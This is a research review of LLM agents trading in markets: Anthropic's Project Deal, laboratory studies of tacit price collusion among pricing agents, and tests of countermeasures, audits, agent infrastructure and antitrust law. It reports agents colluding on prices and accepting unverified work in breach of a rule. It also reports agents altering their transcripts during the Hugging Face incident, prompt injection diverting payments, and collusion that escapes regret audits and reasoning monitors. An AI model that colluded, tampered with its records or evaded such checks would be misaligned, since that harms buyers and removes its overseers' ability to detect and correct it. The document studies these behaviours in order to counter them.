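Anthropic has tested agents in ordinary commerce on a small scale. In Project Vend, it had Claude run a small business from its office. In December 2025 it ran Project Deal, a week-long market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, and each employee's agent had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

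Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run's trades were real, and every agent in that run used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The comparison between models is therefore based on real goods and preferences, but nobody actually paid more because they had the weaker agent.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

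Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage of having Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

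People's instructions made less difference than which model they had. Some told their agents to bargain hard and others to be friendly, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or, after allowing for the asking price, on their sale price. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, by contrast, a few words in the prompt changed prices considerably. One possible reason is that those agents repriced the same product for 300 rounds, so small effects of the prompt could build up, while most items here sold once. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

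A person could easily have prevented some of the mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. Another wrote as if it had just moved house. Neither mistake counted as a failed transaction, just as the unsafe deals in *BazaarBench* counted as completed sales. Most volunteers were still satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Colleagues trading spare belongings have little reason to exploit one another, and Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive. Agents working for companies could face stronger pressure to mislead buyers or manipulate their agents. A week is also too short for agents to learn whom to trust, for customers to switch to a better agent, or for prices to drift.

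### Matching prices with reasons

Each of these records leaves researchers to infer something that a laboratory would have recorded or controlled:

| Record | Coverage | What researchers must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | Every station in Germany, 2016–2018 | Which stations used software, and whether rivals shared a supplier |
| AI pricing adverts | Listed US companies, 2010–2023 | Whether a firm used AI pricing, and why its markup rose |
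| Flash Crash | One day's trading | Whether trading in circles caused prices to fall |
| Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 transcripts from one company's test | Whether agents persuaded one another or reached the same conclusion separately |
| Project Deal | 69 employees of one company | Whether the results would hold among strangers and competing firms |

The petrol data cover a whole country but don't show how the programs chose their prices. The Hugging Face transcripts contain thousands of stated reasons, but they come from an unusual test with impossible tasks and no customers. They also fit the laboratory evidence less well than the petrol data do. In the team tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, a private channel clearly changed what agents wrote but had no clear effect on what they gained. On the message board, talk of an attack led to a real one. The agents there had days to work,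 a shared obstacle and much to gain from one another's discoveries, conditions that Nakamura's short tasks didn't offer.

Companies that supply pricing agents could answer some of the open questions, since they know which competing businesses use their software. If the agents run on LLMs, the suppliers may also have a written explanation for each price. A researcher with access to the customer records and the explanations could check whether prices rose after a second local shop adopted an agent, and read the explanations to see whether either agent had started avoiding price cuts.

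## Tests of countermeasures

When a laboratory market produces high prices, researchers can test remedies by rerunning it with one rule changed. Apart from the constitutions in Chassang's farming simulation, most measures tested this way target collusion, and few target drift.

### Telling agents not to collude

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, put pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents into the market of Calvano and colleagues. The agents had the two prompts of Fish and colleagues: prompt 1 stresses profitability, and prompt 2 mentions that undercutting sells more. Garra then tried three measures separately:

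- A warning in the prompt told the agents that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to penalties.
- Expected damages reduced an agent's profit when prices stayed above the competitive level.
- An entrant, a simple program, drew a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each round and competed for the same customers.

| Measure | Competitive price | Price with prompt 1 | Price with prompt 2 |
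|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.47 | $1.73 (+17%) | $1.40 (−5%) |
| Warning | $1.47 | $1.58 (+7%) | $1.45 (−1%) |
| Expected damages | $1.47 | $1.51 (+2%) | $1.43 (−3%) |
| Random entrant | $1.39 | $1.33 (−5%) | $1.29 (−7%) |

Each price is an average over seven runs. With prompt 1, the warning removed more than half of the overcharge, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. With prompt 2, there was no overcharge to remove.

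Keppo and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion but did not tell them how. With two patient agents, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, 29% below the competitive price and barely above the $1 cost. With one patient and one myopic agent, it fell from $2.00 to $1.05. Only the pair with unequal data ended near the competitive price, at $1.44.

Buyers would welcome a price of $1.04, at least until a seller went out of business. But by the market's demand formula, each seller then earns about 2.2 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition. Either one could raise its price to about $1.33 and earn 7.8, even if its rival stayed at $1.04. That would involve no collusion, so these agents had stopped pursuing lawful profit for their owners as well as unlawful profit. The result shows that a sentence can move prices a long way, but it's hard to call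 it a success for an agent that is supposed to serve its principal. An owner would probably delete the sentence. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have little reason to include one and that outsiders may be unable to check whether they have.

The two studies used different models and wording. Garra warned agents of a possible consequence, which never occurred, and left them to decide how to respond, while Keppo and colleagues gave a direct instruction. GPT-5-mini was also prone to extremes without that instruction. Its myopic agents already charged $1.05, so the instruction may simply have led the patient agents to do the same.

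The model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini ignored a prohibition in another market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms choose how much to make of two products, whose prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each had a different cheaper product. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers scored every run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated output was than in the one-round equilibrium.

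Written rules against collusion, market division and restricting output hardly changed the average score, which was 3.10 without rules and 3.02 with them. For two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. A pricing agent can follow an instruction against collusion by charging less. In the two-product market, an agent that follows the rules has to make more of the product that costs its firm more, but the same text also contains an instruction to maximise its own profit.

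### Making collusion expensive

Garra's expected damages changed the profit figures that the agents saw:

profit shown = profit earned − φ*X*

*X* is a running total of the seller's overcharge. Each round it keeps 90% of its old value and gains 15% of the new overcharge, which is the units sold times the amount by which the price exceeds $1.47. φ is the probability that a regulator detects the overcharge. After an initial period without deductions, φ starts at 2%. It rises once the average price over 25 rounds is more than a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and it also rises after a sudden price increase.

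The agents never saw this formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. The deduction could still work because each agent reads up to 100 rounds of its own results. Damages make high prices look worse in those results, so the agent can respond without understanding the law. If it only receives a warning, its results keep showing that high prices are profitable and go unpenalized.

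Under the formula, two sellers can still earn more than they would by competing. After the deduction, they would keep about 27 per round if they held a price of $1.65, compared with 22 if they competed and about 17 if they held the monopoly price. The agents nevertheless ended at $1.51, perhaps because the deduction left little reward for raising prices further while undercutting remained tempting. With seven runs per condition, the 7-cent gap between the warning and the damages could also be partly due to chance.

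*Institutional AI* combined penalties with public rules. Before each run, software published a graph of the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined, suspended or regaining good standing) and the permitted moves between them. A monitoring program that used fixed thresholds and no language model checked for signs of market division. A second program applied only the sanctions that the graph allowed. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit as violations continued, with a minimum of $200. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards relief. Unlike the agents in Chassang's simulation, these agents did not police one another.

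| Regime, 90 runs each | Average score | Runs scored as severe |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written rules only | 3.02 | 44% |
| Public graph with sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

The scores fell in all six combinations of models. Enforcement resulted in 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs received at least one sanction.

It is less clear whether buyers gained. The monitor checked for specialisation and concentration, which the score also measures, and each round's notice advised firms to "diversify across commodities". Firms that followed this advice would improve their scores whatever happened to prices. In Lin and co-workers' earlier experiment, which this market copies, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Under that experiment's demand figures, each product would then sell for $57.50, compared with about $63 if the two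 firms each maximised their own profit. A run could therefore receive the worst score while buyers paid less than the competitive price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also didn't test the notices without the fines, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests measures against collusion that has already formed, and one of them, a penalty, failed. Instead of trading in a market, two agents check each other's work on computer code. A rule lets them accept work only after reading the complete log, but the log never fits into the messages they can send. Accepting usually earns 10 points, so pairs learn to accept each other's summaries, which Cahyono counts as collusion. It is a mild kind, because the agents could not have accepted any work without breaking the rule.

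| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are blank | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of episodes in which both agents broke the rule. The unexplained penalty had no significant effect, while adding words that named the violation helped a great deal with one model and modestly with another. This reverses the order in Garra's experiment, but the penalties differed. Here, the ten-point penalty only cancelled the reward for accepting correct work, so agents would earn no more by rejecting it. They also had only four episodes to learn from, compared with 300 rounds in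 Garra's experiment. Together, the experiments suggest that an unexplained penalty must be large enough and last long enough for agents to see the difference in their results.

### Changing who takes part

A third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices more than anything else Garra tried. Ordinary competition explains some of the drop, since a third seller reduces the competitive price from $1.47 to $1.39. But agents with prompt 1 cut their price by 40 cents, five times that 8-cent reduction. When Keppo and colleagues added a third LLM agent, it had the opposite effect, and all three charged the monopoly price. Garra's entrant never reacted to the other sellers, so they could not influence its price by raising their own or starting a price war. It would be awkward as a policy, because somebody would have to run a real shop, with stock and customers, that sets its prices at random.

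Mixing models made no reliable difference in *Institutional AI*. Without rules, the three mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the three matched pairs 2.98. This fits the earlier evidence that differences between sellers help in some markets but not in others.

Replacing one of the colluding agents also did little to stop collusion while the reward for it remained. After Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh one, the pair was colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When the newcomer ran on a different model from its partner, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. With no reward, the newcomers never broke the rule, but the old colluders still accepted unverified work in 56–99% of their decisions.

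The most effective countermeasure was to remove the obstacle by letting the agents send complete logs. When Cahyono did this and planted faulty work, agents that had previously colluded accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This fix isn't available for pricing agents, because their incentive to collude is profit. Cahyono also tried two markets but abandoned them because new agents didn't start out competitive, so lasting collusion couldn't be distinguished from ordinary behaviour.

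### Training agents with other agents

An owner might hope to train the tendency out of an agent. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning in the same pricing market. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would. What it learned depended on its training partner:

- In self-play, it learned to charge about $1.50, close to the competitive price.
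- Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to charge about $2.00 and never to undercut.
- Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match price cuts. Two copies of the resulting agent then kept prices at about $2.00, and in four of nine training runs they responded strongly enough to make a 10% price cut unprofitable.

The agent trained through self-play had only learned to add half a unit of currency to its cost, so self-play may not be the remedy it appears to be. When Tran and Yu multiplied costs and customers' budgets by ten, the agent charged 10.50, although the competitive price was then 14.73. It would have passed a test in the original market without having learned to compete. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports a related problem in other multi-agent tasks, where neither reward nor cooperation reliably indicated the other,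 even under a single training method.

### Auditing a seller by its regret

An audit tries to find out afterwards whether the agents colluded, without interfering with them. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing each seller's swap regret, which is how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war fails the test, because undercutting would have earned it more in each round taken by itself.

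The auditor needs three things from every round: the price, the quantity sold, and the probability the program gave to each price it might have charged. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs. It doesn't need the program's code or its rivals' records. Suppose a program charges €10 with probability 80% and €8 with probability 20%, and five rounds go as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
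|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €10 | €10 | €8 | €10 | €10 |
| Units sold | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If each unit costs €4, the seller earned €40 in round 3 and €30 in each of the others. To estimate what a price would have earned per round if charged every time, the auditor divides the total earned at that price by the probability of choosing it and by the number of rounds. For €8 this gives 40 ÷ 0.2 ÷ 5 = €40, and for €10 it gives 120 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 5 = €30. Replacing €10 with €8 would have gained €10 in the 80% of rounds when the program chooses €10, so the regret is €8 per round. This regret is a quarter of the €32 the seller earned on average and would exceed any reasonable threshold.

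Suppose the seller's costs could be as high as €6. At that cost both prices earn €20, the regret is zero, and the seller passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same weakness in simulated Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. The audit calculated high regret for these sellers when it used a narrow and accurate range of costs, and low regret when the range extended far above the true cost.

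Five rounds are far too few in practice. A third of the time, this program would not have tried €8. The first version of the audit therefore requires a program to give every price some chance of being chosen. The refined version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices, so a seller passes only if its regret is low under every outcome consistent with the data.

With enough data, an audit very probably passes a seller whose regret is below the chosen threshold and fails one whose regret is at least twice the threshold, even at the most favourable plausible cost. A pass means the seller was responding well to its market, if its costs were what the auditor assumed. It doesn't mean the price was low. It also doesn't show whether rivals were responding well, so a regulator would have to audit every seller.

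Honest sellers' prices vary somewhat at random. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes how colluding sellers could keep the same spread of prices while secretly moving them up and down together. The paper proves that a test of one seller's price levels would flag colluding sellers no more often than it wrongly flags honest ones. A regret audit lenient enough to pass honest sellers with noisy prices would pass the colluding sellers too.

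Agents that reason in text are harder to audit because most of them name a single price and give no probabilities. An auditor could estimate the probabilities by running the same prompt many times, if the model were still available. The auditor could also pool the prices set over a period. Hartline and colleagues show that this can work for programs that change slowly, but an LLM agent may rewrite its plan after one bad round. The summary agents of Bichler and colleagues give a probability for each price, so they would suit the audit well. Each audit covers only one record of sales, so a new prompt or model would need a new audit.

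### Provoking a response and reading the reasons

Tran and Yu's audit tests directly for punishment. They copy a running market with its agents, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare its rival's next price in the two versions. A seller that considers only the current round would still follow by 29–44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. Of nine language models that set prices without special training or orders to punish, only GPT-5.2 exceeded that range, matching the cut in full. Tran and Yu attribute most of the other high prices to crude rules, such as anchoring on the currency. The method needs a working copy of each agent, which a regulator could get only from the agent's owner or supplier.

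Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal collusion, even when that reasoning is accurate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found that GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level, although its stated reasons matched what drove its prices better than those of any other model tested with three sellers. An agent may honestly report that it is watching its rival and protecting its margin, and a monitor that looks for deception or talk of a conspiracy would not flag this.

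### Asking a person to approve

Design guides often recommend human approval at set points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, has an agent ask a person when its chance of success seems low, when an action can't be undone, or when the cost exceeds a spending limit. Measurements of how many bad deals such a rule prevents are hard to find. Approval would probably catch plain mistakes, such as the purchase of a duplicate snowboard in Project Deal. It might do less to prevent bad prices, since the project's volunteers hardly noticed when a weaker model had bargained for them.

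### Effects, and agents that adapt

In most of these tests, agents could adjust to a measure during a run, which lasted from a few episodes to 300 rounds. None of the researchers then let owners rewrite the prompts, or trained the agents, to evade the measure. That would be a much harder test. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that automatic rewriting of prompts can produce more stable tacit collusion, which carries over to new markets. An owner could use the same method with a penalty or an audit in place.

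| Measure | Acts on | Measured effect | Tested against agents that adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Garra) | Instruction | $1.73 → $1.58; competitive price $1.47 | Within a run |
| Instruction to avoid collusion (Keppo and colleagues) | Instruction | $2.31 → $1.04; competitive price $1.47 | Within a run |
| Written rules (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Instruction | Severe runs 50% → 44%, no reliable change | Within a run |
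| Expected damages (Garra) | Incentive | $1.73 → $1.51; competitive price $1.47 | Within a run, without knowing the formula |
| Public graph with sanctions (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Incentive and instruction | Severe runs 50% → 6% | Within a run, with public notices |
| Unexplained penalty (Cahyono) | Incentive | No significant change | For four episodes |
| Penalty with audit message (Cahyono) | Incentive and instruction | Collusion 83–100% → 19–86% | For four episodes |
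| Random entrant (Garra) | Market structure | $1.73 → $1.33; competitive price falls to $1.39 | Within a run |
| Mixed models (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Market structure | No reliable change | Within a run |
| Newcomer on a different model (Cahyono) | Market structure | Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs | For up to five episodes |
| Self-play training (Tran and Yu) | The model's weights | Near the competitive price, until the currency changed | No |
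| Regret audit (Hartline and colleagues) | Audit | Detected high-priced Q-learning sellers only with accurate cost limits | No |
| Forced price cut (Tran and Yu) | Audit | Found punishment in one of nine models | No |

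## Proposed infrastructure and law for agent markets

Garra could add a third seller to a laboratory market, and Cahyono could wipe both agents' memories. Nobody has that authority over a market where thousands of households and companies run their own agents. Rules for such a market have to come from the software agents use to meet and pay, or from the law. Researchers have proposed a lot of this software, but most of it is untried in real markets. Competition law is already in force, though legislators wrote most of it with human conspirators in mind.

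### Planned and accidental markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin (whether somebody designs the economy or it grows as people adopt agents) and by permeability (how easily events inside it affect the human economy, and the reverse). If nothing changes, they expect a large, permeable economy that nobody planned.

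A crash among agents could cost people real money, as the Flash Crash did. A fully sealed market would be safe but useless, so Tomašev and colleagues consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it. Suppose agents trade in credits, and the operator converts at most 1% of all credits into euros per day. If a fault let one agent take every credit in the market, its owner could cash in only 1% of them on the first day, which would give people time to investigate.

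Shops would have to put up this barrier together, because a shop that accepted only credits would lose customers to shops that take euros. Tomašev and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the unplanned outcome. Most of the agent orders that Forter counted went through shops' ordinary web pages, which fits that forecast.

### An auction with equal budgets

When agents bargain for different people, the richer person or the one with the better agent tends to win. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agent the same amount of an agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division is fair if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own.

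Suppose three residents of a building share 15 evening delivery slots and 15 hours at a car charger each week. Each resident's agent has 100 credits to spend.

| Resident | Value of a delivery slot | Value of a charging hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 |
| Cleo | 2 | 2 |

The auction software adjusts the two prices until demand matches supply, which happens at 10 credits for either item. Ana's agent buys ten slots, Ben's buys ten hours, and Cleo's can buy five of each. Ana and Ben each get a bundle worth 30 to them, and Cleo gets one worth 20. If the building had given everyone five of each, all three would have had bundles worth 20. The auction also passes the envy test, because nobody values another resident's bundle above their own.

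The bids carry information because a credit spent on deliveries can't also pay for charging. Agents can also save credits. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

The auction fails if an agent misunderstands what its user wants. Suppose Ana's agent has misread her habits and bids as if she wanted charging hours three times as much as delivery slots. The price of an hour rises to 13.3 credits, and the price of a slot falls to 6.7. Ana gets 7.5 hours, worth 7.5 to her, while Cleo gets all 15 slots, which Ana would have valued at 45. The result still passes the envy test because the software can apply the test only to the preferences agents report.

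The budgets also have to stay equal. If Ben buys another 100 credits from outside the building, both prices rise to 13.3. He then gets all 15 hours, Ana's share drops from ten slots to 7.5, and Cleo would prefer Ben's bundle to her own. Registering an imaginary fourth resident would have the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "proof of personhood", a credential showing that an agent represents a real and unique person.

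They concede that a more capable agent may bid better or make better use of what it wins, and that people without agents would need another way to take part. In Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices on the same budget, which supports the first concern.

### Markets organised around public goals

In a "mission economy", a public body would pay agents for progress towards a goal that people had chosen collectively. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting small, for example with a university's energy grid, a city's autonomous delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. On a campus, each building's agent might earn credits by using less power at busy times and spend them when a laboratory needed more.

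This would give agents with different principals a reason to serve a common purpose. But they would earn credits for whatever the operator measured. If credits rewarded a fall in consumption from one hour to the next, an agent could heat an empty hall at four o'clock to "save" power at five. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem of reward hacking. They also cite criticisms of existing human-run mission programmes, including that governments pick winners and that progress on one goal can harm another.

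### Identity, reputation and logs

An agent can prove its identity by signing messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Tomašev and colleagues propose decentralised identifiers, which are names that owners control without a central registry. Each identifier links to a file containing the public keys.

Signatures work only if someone checks them, and at least one agent in the Hugging Face incident didn't. A market would be safer if its software rejected unverified messages before any agent read them.

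A signature doesn't show whether the signer is honest, so Tomašev and colleagues add credentials. A marketplace might sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 orders. The seller shows the statement to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature and decides whether to trust the marketplace. Such a statement would have given the buyers in *Toolflation* evidence beyond the sellers' own descriptions.

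The credential's reliability depends on how the marketplace defines a completed order. A count of completed sales, for example, would have included the unsafe deals in *BazaarBench*. Sellers could also abandon a bad reputation, since some identifiers require no registration and an owner can create a new one at any time. Buyers' agents could protect themselves by avoiding newcomers, but honest new shops would then struggle to get started.

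Tomašev and colleagues also want a tamper-proof log of every agent's actions. If each entry named the mandate behind the action, an investigator could trace a purchase back to a person or company. Some agents altered their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack, and a log that agents could only add to would prevent such changes. Logs are less useful when no single agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues point out that some behaviour emerges only from the group. A complete record of two pricing agents, for example, might show each making reasonable decisions.

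### What a mandate can verify

A mandate is a checkable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases. The household's dishwasher shows what such a record could establish. Suppose an app turns the request into these conditions:

- one dishwasher, with a stated noise level of at most 42 decibels
- a total price of at most €600
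- delivery by the end of next week
- any seller with a valid credential

A member of the household signs the mandate on a phone. The agent negotiates, and the shop signs an order for a particular dishwasher at €570, including the extended warranty. The payment firm checks the signatures, compares the order with the mandate, and releases the money. It also marks the mandate as used, so the agent can't buy a second dishwasher with it.

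| Part of the purchase | What the payment firm can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The household's key signed the mandate | Whether the person understood the conditions |
| Amount | €570 is within the limit | Whether it is a good price, or whether rival shops' agents are keeping prices high |
| Item | The order names a dishwasher with a suitable stated noise level | Whether it is really that quiet, or fits the kitchen |
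| Seller | The shop holds the registered key | Whether the shop will deliver on time |
| Warranty | No condition forbids it | Whether the household wanted it |

If €60 of the price is for the warranty, the household has paid for something it never asked for, even though the purchase passed every check. The household could add a condition forbidding extras, but the software would then reject a free warranty too. The agent in Project Deal that bought its owner a duplicate snowboard would also have satisfied any mandate to buy a snowboard within the budget.

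A mandate is more useful against an agent that clearly exceeds its authority. In Microsoft's simulated market, prompt injection diverted payments to an attacker. A mandate that named acceptable sellers would have blocked those payments, but one that accepted any registered shop would have allowed them if the attacker had registered.

A mandate could also raise the price if the seller can read it. A selling agent that sees a limit of €600 has little reason to accept €570. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The buying agent could prove that its budget covers the price without disclosing the budget. It should give this proof only once, after agreeing on the price, because a seller could soon discover the limit by requesting proofs for €580, €590, €600 and €610.

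### Spending limits and automatic halts

A spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase, whatever the cause. The limit has to cover any helpers the agent creates. If an agent with €600 to spend launches three helpers and gives each its own €600 limit, the household could lose €1,800. Reid and colleagues advise that a helper generally receive only part of its parent agent's authority. The payment firm would also need to count all the purchases against one total.

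An automatic halt can stop many agents at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Monitoring programs would flag unusual activity in the market. A second set of programs could freeze an account or transaction while collecting records. People would review only the hardest cases.

A halt works best against a fast feedback loop. If a marketplace suspended any listing whose price doubled within a week, a listing whose price rose as fast as those of the two Amazon bots would reach the limit on the third day. But sellers whose prices settled 22% above the competitive level would never trigger the rule, and neither would a buying agent that slowly came to favour agreeable shops.

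According to the American regulators' report on the Flash Crash, the exchange's software paused trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds, after which their price stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling. A halt in one market may therefore do little for others connected to it. Halts can also do harm. The price of generators may double after a storm for good reasons, and suspending sales would leave people without them.

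### Who can apply each control

Reid and colleagues classify controls by what they do. Some, such as spending limits, prevent failures, and others, such as halts, limit the damage. Assurance activities test whether those controls work. They call identity and logging "foundational" because other controls depend on them.

Who can apply a control depends on which of the three governance settings the agents are in. For the measures described so far, their framework implies roughly this division:

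| Control | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and logs | The organisation | The marketplace operator or the members jointly | No one alone; participants need shared public standards |
| Mandates and spending limits | The organisation | Each member, subject to the marketplace's rules | Each organisation, for its own agents only |
| Halts | The organisation can stop everything | The operator can suspend members' agents | Each organisation can withdraw only its own agents |
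| Tests of the whole group | The organisation | Members must cooperate | No one has access to all the agents |

An open environment therefore has the widest range of risks and the fewest people able to act on them. Reid and colleagues note that an agent's identity may be temporary and that threats of dismissal or legal liability, which deter people, don't apply to it. They argue that an identifiable person or organisation should answer for each agent's actions. They do not prescribe a fixed set of controls, because a failure tolerable in one use may be unacceptable in another.

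Some of the gaps need public action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo based on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, sets out five areas:

- **Identify:** standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that someone can trace responsibility.
- **Evaluate:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict and collusion.
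- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring and automatic containment that work at the speed of the agents.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

Of these, the group tests would help most against tacit collusion, which an ID or an incident report could easily miss. The reporting channel might have helped in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents that considered telling a human saw no way to do it.

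### The RealPage settlement

American law has already dealt with a shared pricing program, though not one that bargained for itself. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two alleged agreements by landlords that restrained competition: one to share confidential data through the software, and one to use the software to align their prices.

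The software drew on competing landlords' lease renewals, rental applications and occupancy forecasts. It also contained "guardrails" that, according to the government, overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. The settlement of November 2025 restricts both the data and the design:

- With limited exceptions, the software can't use rivals' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
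- RealPage can train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and anyone who uses automatic acceptance must set the conditions individually.
- Any limits on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months.

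RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). North Carolina's own case continues, WSOC-TV reported, and the landlord Greystar agreed to pay $7 million to settle with several states. Because RealPage settled, the case produced no ruling on whether its software broke the law.

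Cao and Hu's model of a shared adviser suggests that the right to reject recommendations could help restore competition, but only if landlords used it often.

### What counts as a conspiracy

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Daniel Glad explained how the Justice Department's criminal antitrust office thinks about pricing programs shared by competitors. The office pictures the program as the hub of a wheel and the firms that use it as spokes. The deciding factor is whether the competitors have an agreement among themselves, which forms the wheel's "rim". Without one, each firm may just have an ordinary contract with a software supplier.

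Courts have disagreed about what plaintiffs must allege for a case to go forward. In December 2024, a Seattle court let a case against the rental software company Yardi proceed. Two other courts dismissed cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't described an agreement among the hotels.

Glad applied the same reasoning to language models. If two competitors give a model confidential data, and each understands that its data will shape the other's prices, the model could be the hub of a conspiracy. A person who uses an agent to coordinate with rivals is as responsible as one who does it directly. Glad also expects software to leave better evidence than a secret meeting, because every query and change of settings creates a record. Engineers and sales staff may also know how the system works, and the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in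 January 2026.

California has gone somewhat further with *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, in force since January 2026. The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another party into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The definition doesn't require the data to be confidential, so two shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's public prices might be using a common pricing algorithm, though a court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion.

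For this reason, Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the prohibition may add little to existing law. The more important change may be procedural, because the California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), which created the prohibition, lets a case begin if a conspiracy is plausible, even if the complaint doesn't rule out independent action. That could let plaintiffs see the agents' logs. But the law doesn't affect firms that use their own pricing tools, as Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out, so it would not cover two separately developed agents that learned not to undercut each other.

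### British and European guidance

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), advises them to test agents before use, monitor them and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which gives a shop a reason to stop its selling agent from misleading people. However, the guidance has little on what happens when the customer is also an agent.

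On pricing, the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) recommends testing prompts with different wording and adding explicit instructions against collusion. The experiments support the testing more clearly than the instructions, which had almost no effect in some cases and brought prices down to barely above cost in others.

The CMA also has unusually useful powers, since it can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination without first proving an agreement. According to Paul Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses*, a 2024 act lets it test companies' algorithms directly. That could make an audit like Tran and Yu's possible. In March 2026, the CMA opened its first major case on information sharing through algorithms. The case concerns hotels.

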